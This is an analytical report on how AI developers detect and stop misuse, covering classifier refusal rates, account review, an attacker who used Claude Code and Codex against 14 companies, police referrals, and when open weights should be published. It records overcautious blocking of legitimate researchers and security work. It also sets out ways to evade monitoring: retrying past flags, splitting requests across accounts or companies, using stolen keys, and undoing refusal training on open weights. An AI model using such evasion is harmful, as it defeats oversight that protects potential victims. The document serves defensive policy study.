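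The Anthropic researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. An earlier generation had refused 0.38%. On a service with 100 million requests a day, 0.05% is 50,000 refusals, but the developer doesn't need a person to review each one.

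Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got it to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the system stops attackers who need broad help, but weaker evidence that it stops someone who needs one particular answer, because a weakness counted as serious only if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. An earlier two-stage version also survived its main test, but more expert testers then defeated it with a lot of effort and automated tools.

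Anthropic at first accepted far more false alarms in biology on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this let the company release the model for other uses while it improved the classifier. Harmful and useful biology can look alike. For example, scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. After Anthropic narrowed the restrictions in August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

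Blocking a request in real time shows attackers that the attempt failed, so they can change it and try again. Greenblatt's plan was meant to avoid this. A hidden safeguard gives away less, but it leaves honest users wondering why the model has become worse. Anthropic tried hidden safeguards for some Fable 5 requests and apologised in June 2026. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the switch to a weaker model visible (quoted in Willison, 2026).

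Anthropic now charges users for some requests, including biology requests, even if a classifier blocks them before the model answers, according to its help pages. This makes it more expensive to practice getting past the classifiers. The charge applies only in categories where false alarms are rarest. A few cents won't deter a terrorist, but the charges could add up for someone who runs hundreds of thousands of automated attempts.

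### Reviewing an account over time

Slower monitoring covers an account's activity over days or weeks, so it can connect requests that seem harmless separately. It works best against campaigns that last long enough for someone to investigate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including fake dating apps, surveillance of dissidents and attacks on government networks. One suspected Russian espionage group had targeted more than 20 organisations.

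Many of these attackers did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. Criminals whom the company linked to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. In another case, they began stealing data in bulk within hours of gaining access. A weekly review would have been too late to protect that victim, though it could still have protected the next one. Anthropic also detected the state-linked spying campaign of 2025 too late to prevent every break-in.

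Nobody knows how many operations Anthropic missed, so these cases can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models. This could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models worked, that attackers didn't need such capable models, or that the most careful attackers escaped notice.

### Fourteen companies and ten flags

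An unusually complete record of an attacker missed by monitoring became public in June 2026. He had broken into someone else's server and used it to run Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The server's owner found his files and gave them to the security research group OALABS Research, which published its findings in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The files contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence that he had broken into at least 14 companies.

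The attacker seems to have had little skill. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he often gave vague instructions and left Claude to find weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

Across all those sessions, Claude flagged a policy violation nine times and Codex once. The attacker usually got around the flags. The monitoring met the formula's standard of at least one flag, but Greenblatt's calculation assumes that the first flag leads to a ban. Here, each flag interrupted one piece of work and the attacker could try again, so his large number of requests helped the developers much less than it should have.

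Part of the reason is that his requests resembled those of professional testers, who break into systems and write exploits with the owner's permission. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody can tell attackers from testers without knowing what the user intends, which requires context from outside the conversation. Claude's safeguards mistakenly blocked the researchers several times when they used it to build a harmless tool for reading the logs. A stricter monitor might have caught more of the attacker's sessions, but it would also have interrupted more of the people investigating him.

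The account's history might have revealed more than any single request. The attacker had copied the Claude account, along with its past sessions, from the server of a software developer who used it for website design and other ordinary projects. A sudden change from building websites to attacking companies is suspicious even if every request has an innocent explanation. Checking the account holder's identity would have led to the developer rather than the attacker.

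The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were already out of date, so the case doesn't test the newest safeguards. Anthropic accepts that security professionals build exploits and break into systems as part of their job, and says that whether this is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. To deal with uncertainty about users' intent, Fable 5's classifiers block most of this work for everyone.

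### After a developer finds something

Once reviewers decide that a user is dangerous, a developer can ban the account, tell the police, or both. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company didn't break the figure down by type of threat. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it gave no baseline either, so readers can't tell from the figure whether OpenAI reports too many people or too few.

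Some referrals have led to arrests. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) describes a man in Florida who told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kill his former girlfriend. An automated system flagged the conversations, OpenAI's reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI, which passed the information to the local sheriff about six days before the arrest in May. The man pleaded guilty and received probation. Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) reports a felony charge against a woman in Florida who had described violent ideas to Claude.

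Banning a user without telling the police can leave the danger in place. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over activity related to gun violence but didn't alert the police. Eight months later, that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI says the conversations hadn't met its threshold for contacting the police, and its chief executive later apologised for not doing so. Nobody has established whether a report would have prevented the killings.

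Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia have since sued. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) points out in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that a company looking for dangerous users may face more legal responsibility than one that never looks. It also risks a privacy complaint if it reports someone and a negligence claim if it doesn't. Developers need to decide in advance how specific and imminent a threat must be before they report a user, and who makes that decision.

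These cases involved people who talked to a chatbot about violence. They show that a referral can work within days, which is fast enough for some threats. The same process might miss a careful person who asks technical questions about a pathogen and never mentions a victim.

### Many accounts and several companies

An attacker can make monitoring less effective by spreading requests over several accounts. Suppose someone needs 100 harmful answers, and the developer flags 5% of requests. With one account, the chance of at least one flag is 99.4%. With ten accounts making ten requests each, that chance is the same, but each account has a 60% chance of finishing its share without being flagged. The developer will ban about four accounts, and the attacker can replace them unless the developer works out that all ten belong to the same person.

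Stolen accounts make that connection harder to see. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an API key (the code that lets a program use a model) stolen from a victim. The software developer in the OALABS case had a genuine history with Claude. A model developer that relies on identity checks also needs to notice unusual behaviour and let the real owner of an account shut a thief out quickly.

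Attackers also use more than one company's models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's Talos security group of logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The logs came from tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) reports a single campaign that used both products against government and financial targets in four countries.

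If someone divides 100 requests equally among five companies that each flag 5%, any one company has a 64% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is still 99.4%, but that helps only if that company warns the others. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate. For frauds and ordinary break-ins, a warning after a few days can still prevent many crimes. For a catastrophe that needs only a few answers, each company has to block the dangerous ones itself, because each may see too little to recognise the plan. Sharing warnings doesn't help if the attacker uses a private copy of an open-weight model.

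### What monitoring costs everyone else

In the earlier example, company staff read about 100,000 innocent conversations a day to find five harmful requests. Many of these would contain things people might not want a stranger to see, such as an illness, an unpublished discovery or a weakness in an employer's network. Greenblatt thought developers should tell users that requests to powerful models aren't private, much as emails to a contractor aren't. That may be reasonable for a specialised biology service, but it is harder to accept for a chatbot that people use for personal advice.

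Reviewing accounts also requires keeping records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers both the public Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These records can help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they could also expose customers' secrets to a thief, a dishonest employee or a government with a court order.

Huxiu describes the worry that users will censor themselves if they know a company might report them, including some who need help with violent thoughts. Monitoring would then miss the signals it depends on, and those users might lose a chance to be talked out of violence. American law allows companies to disclose messages in an emergency but leaves them a lot of discretion over when to do so.

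A developer can reduce these drawbacks by matching the monitoring to the harm. Automated classifiers can block dangerous biology on the main service without a person reading anything, and a small random sample can be enough to find accounts that commit fraud all day. Human experts can then concentrate on the vetted biology service, whose users have agreed to closer scrutiny. Hacking is the hardest case because a single request often reveals too little, and the developer may need weeks of an account's history to recognise an attack. Deleting that history sooner would protect honest security testers, whose records describe their clients' weaknesses, but it would make someone like the OALABS attacker harder to find.

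## When should a model's weights be published?

Publishing a model's weights is easiest to justify when the model adds little to what attackers can already use, or when society can repair the damage afterwards. At least one of these conditions often holds for fraud and routine hacking, but neither holds when a model gives many people real help with a pandemic weapon. Withholding weights may only delay the spread of a capability, because other developers usually match it within months and any of them may publish their weights.

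### How a capability spreads

Capabilities would spread even if nobody published weights, because training keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to label pictures with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, and better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates would cut a $1,000 cost to about $6 in four years, close to the actual $5.

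When training gets cheaper, more actors can afford to train a model with a given capability (the access effect). Each actor also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect), which raises the limit of what the strongest actor can do.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". The investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the investor has a much better model. Here is the same sequence with invented numbers, where the three can spend $100 million, $5 million and $10,000, and the cost of training falls by 80% a year.

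| Year | Cost of training a model with Capability X | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | Nobody |
| 1 | $100 million | The investor |
| 3 | $4 million | The investor and the company |
| 7 | $6,400 | All three |

If the investor publishes the weights in year 1, the company gets the capability two years sooner and the individual six years sooner, because they only have to pay to run the model, not to train one.

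The performance effect matters less for tasks where improving the model soon stops helping. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Some kinds of fraud may be similar. Once a model can chat convincingly enough to fool a victim, a more capable one adds little, and the harm depends on how many criminals have such a model. Small improvements matter more in hacking, where a defender whose model is slightly better than the attacker's can find a flaw first and fix it.

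The example assumes that everyone's budget stays the same, but the leaders have been spending more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. This increased spending widens the gap between the best model and the best one an ordinary company can train, unless a developer with a large budget publishes its weights.

### How far behind open models are

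The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. The second was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models may therefore be further behind in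 sustaining a long attack than in the separate skills it requires.

AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from only a few simulated networks, with no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI also didn't adapt its set-up to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In the US, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a four-month lag in hacking, which matches the short-task result, and a six-month lag in overall ability.

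AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict how quickly open models would match the jump that closed models made in April. None of the earlier models that Anterola and colleagues list had completed the 32-step attack. Then GPT-5.5 completed it in two of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. A lag of a few months matters much more if a model becomes able to finish an attack in that time.

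The next estimate came in October from Epoch AI, which combines several hacking tests into a single score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Barry estimates the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Epoch AI's estimate seems longer than AISI's because the two count differently. AISI counted from the closed model's release to the open one's. Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for almost two months. Counting to the day Z.ai published them gives about four to six months, so these estimates show no sign that the lag has grown. Mantell and Stewart also advise caution, since some models' scores come from only a few tests.

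Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put two new open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, 93 and 177 days behind, respectively. Anyone planning around the lag should use the shortest figure, because an attacker needs only the best open model.

When progress is fast, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. By October, the best closed models had reached 171 on Epoch AI's hacking score, 11 points above GLM-5.3. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, when its developer may already have had it for months.

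### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an adaptation buffer. The introduction to a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, describes it as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using this time well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep dangerous AI away from bad actors for good.

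Defenders get the full benefit only if they hear about the capability early. Suppose a developer discovers in January that its model can build exploits but doesn't give the model to software makers until March. If an equally good open model appears in July, the software makers will have had four months to prepare instead of six. Pilz and colleagues therefore want large developers to test thoroughly for dangerous abilities and share what they find with governments.

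Whether four months is enough depends on the defence. A browser maker that ships weekly updates can fix a lot in that time. But four months is too short for a water company that replaces its control equipment once a decade, or for a parliament to write a law on DNA screening and get every supplier to comply.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. The paper argues that controlling who develops and gets a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. It recommends adaptation as a complement to these controls, not a replacement.

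### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards in downloaded copies, and withdraw the model. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo this easily. A licence offers little extra protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

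In return, users get a model they can run without sending anyone their data and that no company can change or discontinue. Researchers can study its inner workings. An open model may also be less likely to refuse defenders' requests. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models refused to help.

Anterola and colleagues account for the form of release with the exposure factor described earlier, s_r:

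E[H_r] = s_r × E[H]

Here E[H] is the harm they expect AI to add in a year if the public can use the model through its developer's servers, and r is the form of release. They calculate that for a model like Mythos Preview, s_r would have to be about 0.015 to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that E[H] is about $67 billion. They chose many of the inputs themselves, and the result scales with their assumption that cybercrime already costs the world $500 billion a year, so their method is more useful than their estimate.

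A fuller version of the equation gives each kind of attack its own exposure factor, to show who gains from open weights. Suppose that with public access, AI would add $1 billion of harm from invoice fraud, $1 billion from ransomware and $1 billion from state sabotage. Open weights might multiply the harm from fraud by only 1.1, since fraudsters already manage with hosted models, and the harm from sabotage by 1, because the state has its own model. If syndicates value privacy so much that the harm from ransomware triples, the total rises from $3 billion to $5.1 billion, and ransomware accounts for almost all of the increase.

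However, a yearly figure leaves out how long the harm lasts. Suppose misuse of a hosted model costs $100 million a month and the developer withdraws the model after two months, for a total of $200 million. If its weights had been published instead and defences took two years to catch up, the same monthly harm would total $2.4 billion.

### Marginal risk

Some of that $2.4 billion might have happened anyway. If another developer would have published an equally good model six months later, only the first $600 million is due to this release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought this reasoning into the debate. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, other open models or older tools such as search engines. Marginal risk applies the idea of uplift to the decision to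 publish.

The size of the marginal risk depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Publishing adds a lot if | Publishing adds little if |
|---|---|---|
| Volume harm | Criminals have had no private model good enough for the job | They already have one |
| Single-event harm | Many people are just short of being able to succeed | Another obstacle, such as getting materials, still stops them |
| Ceiling harm | The model beats anything the strongest hostile actor has | That actor already has an equally good model |

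For a single-event harm, a modest improvement in the model can raise the risk substantially. Suppose existing open models leave 100,000 people able to start a pandemic, each with a one-in-10-million chance of doing so in a given year. If a slightly better model raises the number to 300,000, the yearly chance of at least one success rises from 1% to 3%. The longer-term risk also matters because nobody can withdraw the model. Over ten years, the chance rises from about 10% to 26%.

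Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a large change. If ten releases in a row each increase the number of capable people by 10%, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but together the releases multiply that number by about 2.6. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with the internet alone.

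### OpenAI tested the worst case first

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make versions of it that were as dangerous as possible, a method its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. Researchers trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles in a programming environment. Testing these versions is more informative than testing the ordinary model, because an attacker can retrain open weights in the same way.

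Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance what was possible. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

The first comparison tests whether the model is too dangerous regardless of what else is available, and the second measures marginal risk. A developer needs both, since if it looked only at other open models, it could approve a very dangerous model because a competitor had just published something similar.

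The method can't rule out that later attackers will find better ways to train the same weights than OpenAI's researchers did, and OpenAI can't take the weights back if they succeed. The comparison with o3 was also less reassuring for biology than for hacking, because o3 had already outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions.

### Z.ai waited two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing its weights until 28 August. It said the model's ability to find and exploit flaws called for more testing and stronger safeguards. According to Cornelißen, the documentation described these abilities as developing faster than expected. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments.

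Publishing GLM-5.3's weights removes most of its safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who runs a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the training comes with the weights. People can often undo that training, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks were usually enough to get round the model's safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified the published model.

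Two weeks was long enough for the partners to find and report some serious flaws, but far too short for most software makers and users to install fixes. The model's size probably gave them more time, because running it takes at least 217 GB of memory. Ordinary laptops don't have that much, though a criminal group could rent a server that does.

Z.ai's defensive case for publishing was that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, instead of depending on the few companies that control closed models like Mythos. Its models had found more than 2,400 flaws by mid-August, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But it could have offered the scans without publishing the weights, so publication matters mainly to defenders who can't send their code to Z.ai or don't want to rely on its permission.

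### The case for holding weights back

The strongest reason to wait is that publication can't be undone. If a developer waits six months and the model turns out to be harmless, users have lost six months of private use, whereas the loss from publishing a model that turns out to be dangerous may have no limit.

Anthropic's case for waiting to publish weights, at least where hacking is concerned, rests on the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders. If the company had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as defenders.

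Özcan and colleagues propose a middle way between open and closed release. Developers would release more powerful models in stages and open them fully only with credible evidence that they can reduce the risks. A developer might start with vetted partners, then offer the model to the public on its own servers, and publish the weights after seeing how people misuse the model. The developer can still act on what it learns at each stage.

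Delaying publication works only if every developer with a comparable model also waits. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If five developers have equally capable models and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back for the next six months, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. One developer's restraint therefore helps most while it has a clear lead, and does little once several others have caught up.

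### The case for accepting that capabilities spread

Uren thinks keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He argued in June 2026 that routine hacking no longer required the best models. The low-skilled attacker who broke into 14 companies had used hosted models, but by then could have automated the work as much with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a private computer.

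Uren therefore wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, by spending less effort on export bans and strict safeguards and more on securing public and private computer systems. Unlike access rules, better security makes a network safer whether the attacker uses an open model, a stolen account or no AI at all.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience over trying to stop AI's spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published on their newsletter's site, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even so, the limits were only somewhat enforceable, and they depended on enriched uranium being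 a scarce physical material that inspectors can look for, whereas model weights are a file that anyone can copy.

This is a strong argument against trying to contain a capability forever, but a weaker one against delaying it. Hardening every hospital and power company takes years, and a few extra months would help a little. Uren was writing about hacking, where each organisation can reduce its own risk. His evidence concerns routine break-ins, which are a volume harm, and doesn't show that society could adapt to a sudden increase in the number of people able to start a pandemic.

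### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same level as Mythos Preview. He therefore argued in autumn 2026 that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He thought there would have been more cyberattacks, but that the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change".

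He also thought people who warned about open models had in effect made a prediction that events could prove wrong. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks. He largely stands by the claim but says he is "nervous about it" and is not a cyber expert. He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software, and that he should have given more credit to those who calmly warned of a new era of instability. He still expects people to muddle through. Finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, and he takes reports of overstretched incident responders as a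 sign that the system was working.

Neither outcome in October would have fixed a weakness in Lambert's comparison. GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months after Mythos Preview, and defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws the whole time. If little happened in September, an open Mythos may have been harmless in April, or the defenders' head start may have worked. Flaws in open-source software were fixed slowly, which favours Lambert's reading, but companies such as Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws during those months.

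A release that only accelerates harm still adds damage. Suppose open models of this quality add $500 million of damage a month until defences improve. Releasing one five months early would add $2.5 billion if defences improved on the same date either way, and less if the early attacks made companies improve their defences sooner. An example of a step change would be attackers using the weights to shut down several power grids that they could not have shut down before.

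### Evidence that could settle the cyber dispute

Damage is a better test of these positions than the number of disclosed vulnerabilities, which also rises when defenders get better at finding them. If open weights cause a step change, attacks that require expert-level exploits should have risen sharply after 28 August, especially among groups that previously could not build them. If Lambert is right, damage should keep rising at roughly the rate already seen with hosted models and older open ones.

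Hosted models have improved at the same time, so a rise in attacks alone wouldn't prove that open weights were responsible. Investigators could look for traces of the model on servers that attackers used, as they did for the 14 companies. They could also compare attacks on Firefox and Chrome users. GLM-5.3 succeeded against Firefox but not Chrome, so a much larger rise in attacks on Firefox users would suggest that the open model contributed.

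Two other measurements would help test the case for delay:

- The share of serious flaws that users have patched by the time an equally capable open model appears. If it is 80%, the delay prevents a lot of harm. If it is 10%, defenders mostly can't use the time.
- What attackers do after a hosted service bans them. If most switch to an open model within a day, as Uren's argument implies, bans achieve little. If many give up or become much slower, keeping the best models hosted still protects people.

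Even if both results favour delaying publication, a longer delay isn't necessarily better. Once most of the users who will ever install a fix have done so, further delay mainly keeps the model from honest people.

### Why biology needs a separate answer

If GLM-5.3 turns out to have done little damage, that won't show that open models are safe in general. AISI says that its cyber results allow no inferences about other capabilities, and there are good reasons not to extend them to biology.

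Hacking produces many incidents, most of them survivable, so people can learn from them and adjust. People learn very little about the risk of a rare catastrophe from years without one. If you think a published model is equally likely to create a 3% or a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic, a year without a pandemic should raise your confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 50.7%. The pandemic may happen before there is enough evidence to tell which figure is right.

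A protein-design model helps defenders less than an exploit-building model does. A security team can use an exploit-building model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone gets hurt. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

The lag may protect people less in biology too. Some biological design tools are much cheaper to train than language models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did. A university group could afford to train a tool like that, so anyone watching only the few companies with enormous budgets might miss it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a finding by SaferAI that GLM-5.2, a general model, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus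 4.7 on biology tasks as well as hacking. The model refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes.

Screening of DNA orders and the need for laboratory skill help protect against biological attacks but not against hacking. A model that scores well on biology questions may therefore add less danger than one that is equally good at hacking. But a developer has to check this before publishing the weights.

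A developer could combine OpenAI's worst-case training with a laboratory trial like the one in which AI barely helped novices. The trial would use harmless organisms and include people with some scientific training, who may gain the most. It would take months, which is roughly the head start that software makers need anyway. If the retrained model made those people much more successful, the developer should keep the weights private, even if the model's hacking skills were no longer a reason to wait.
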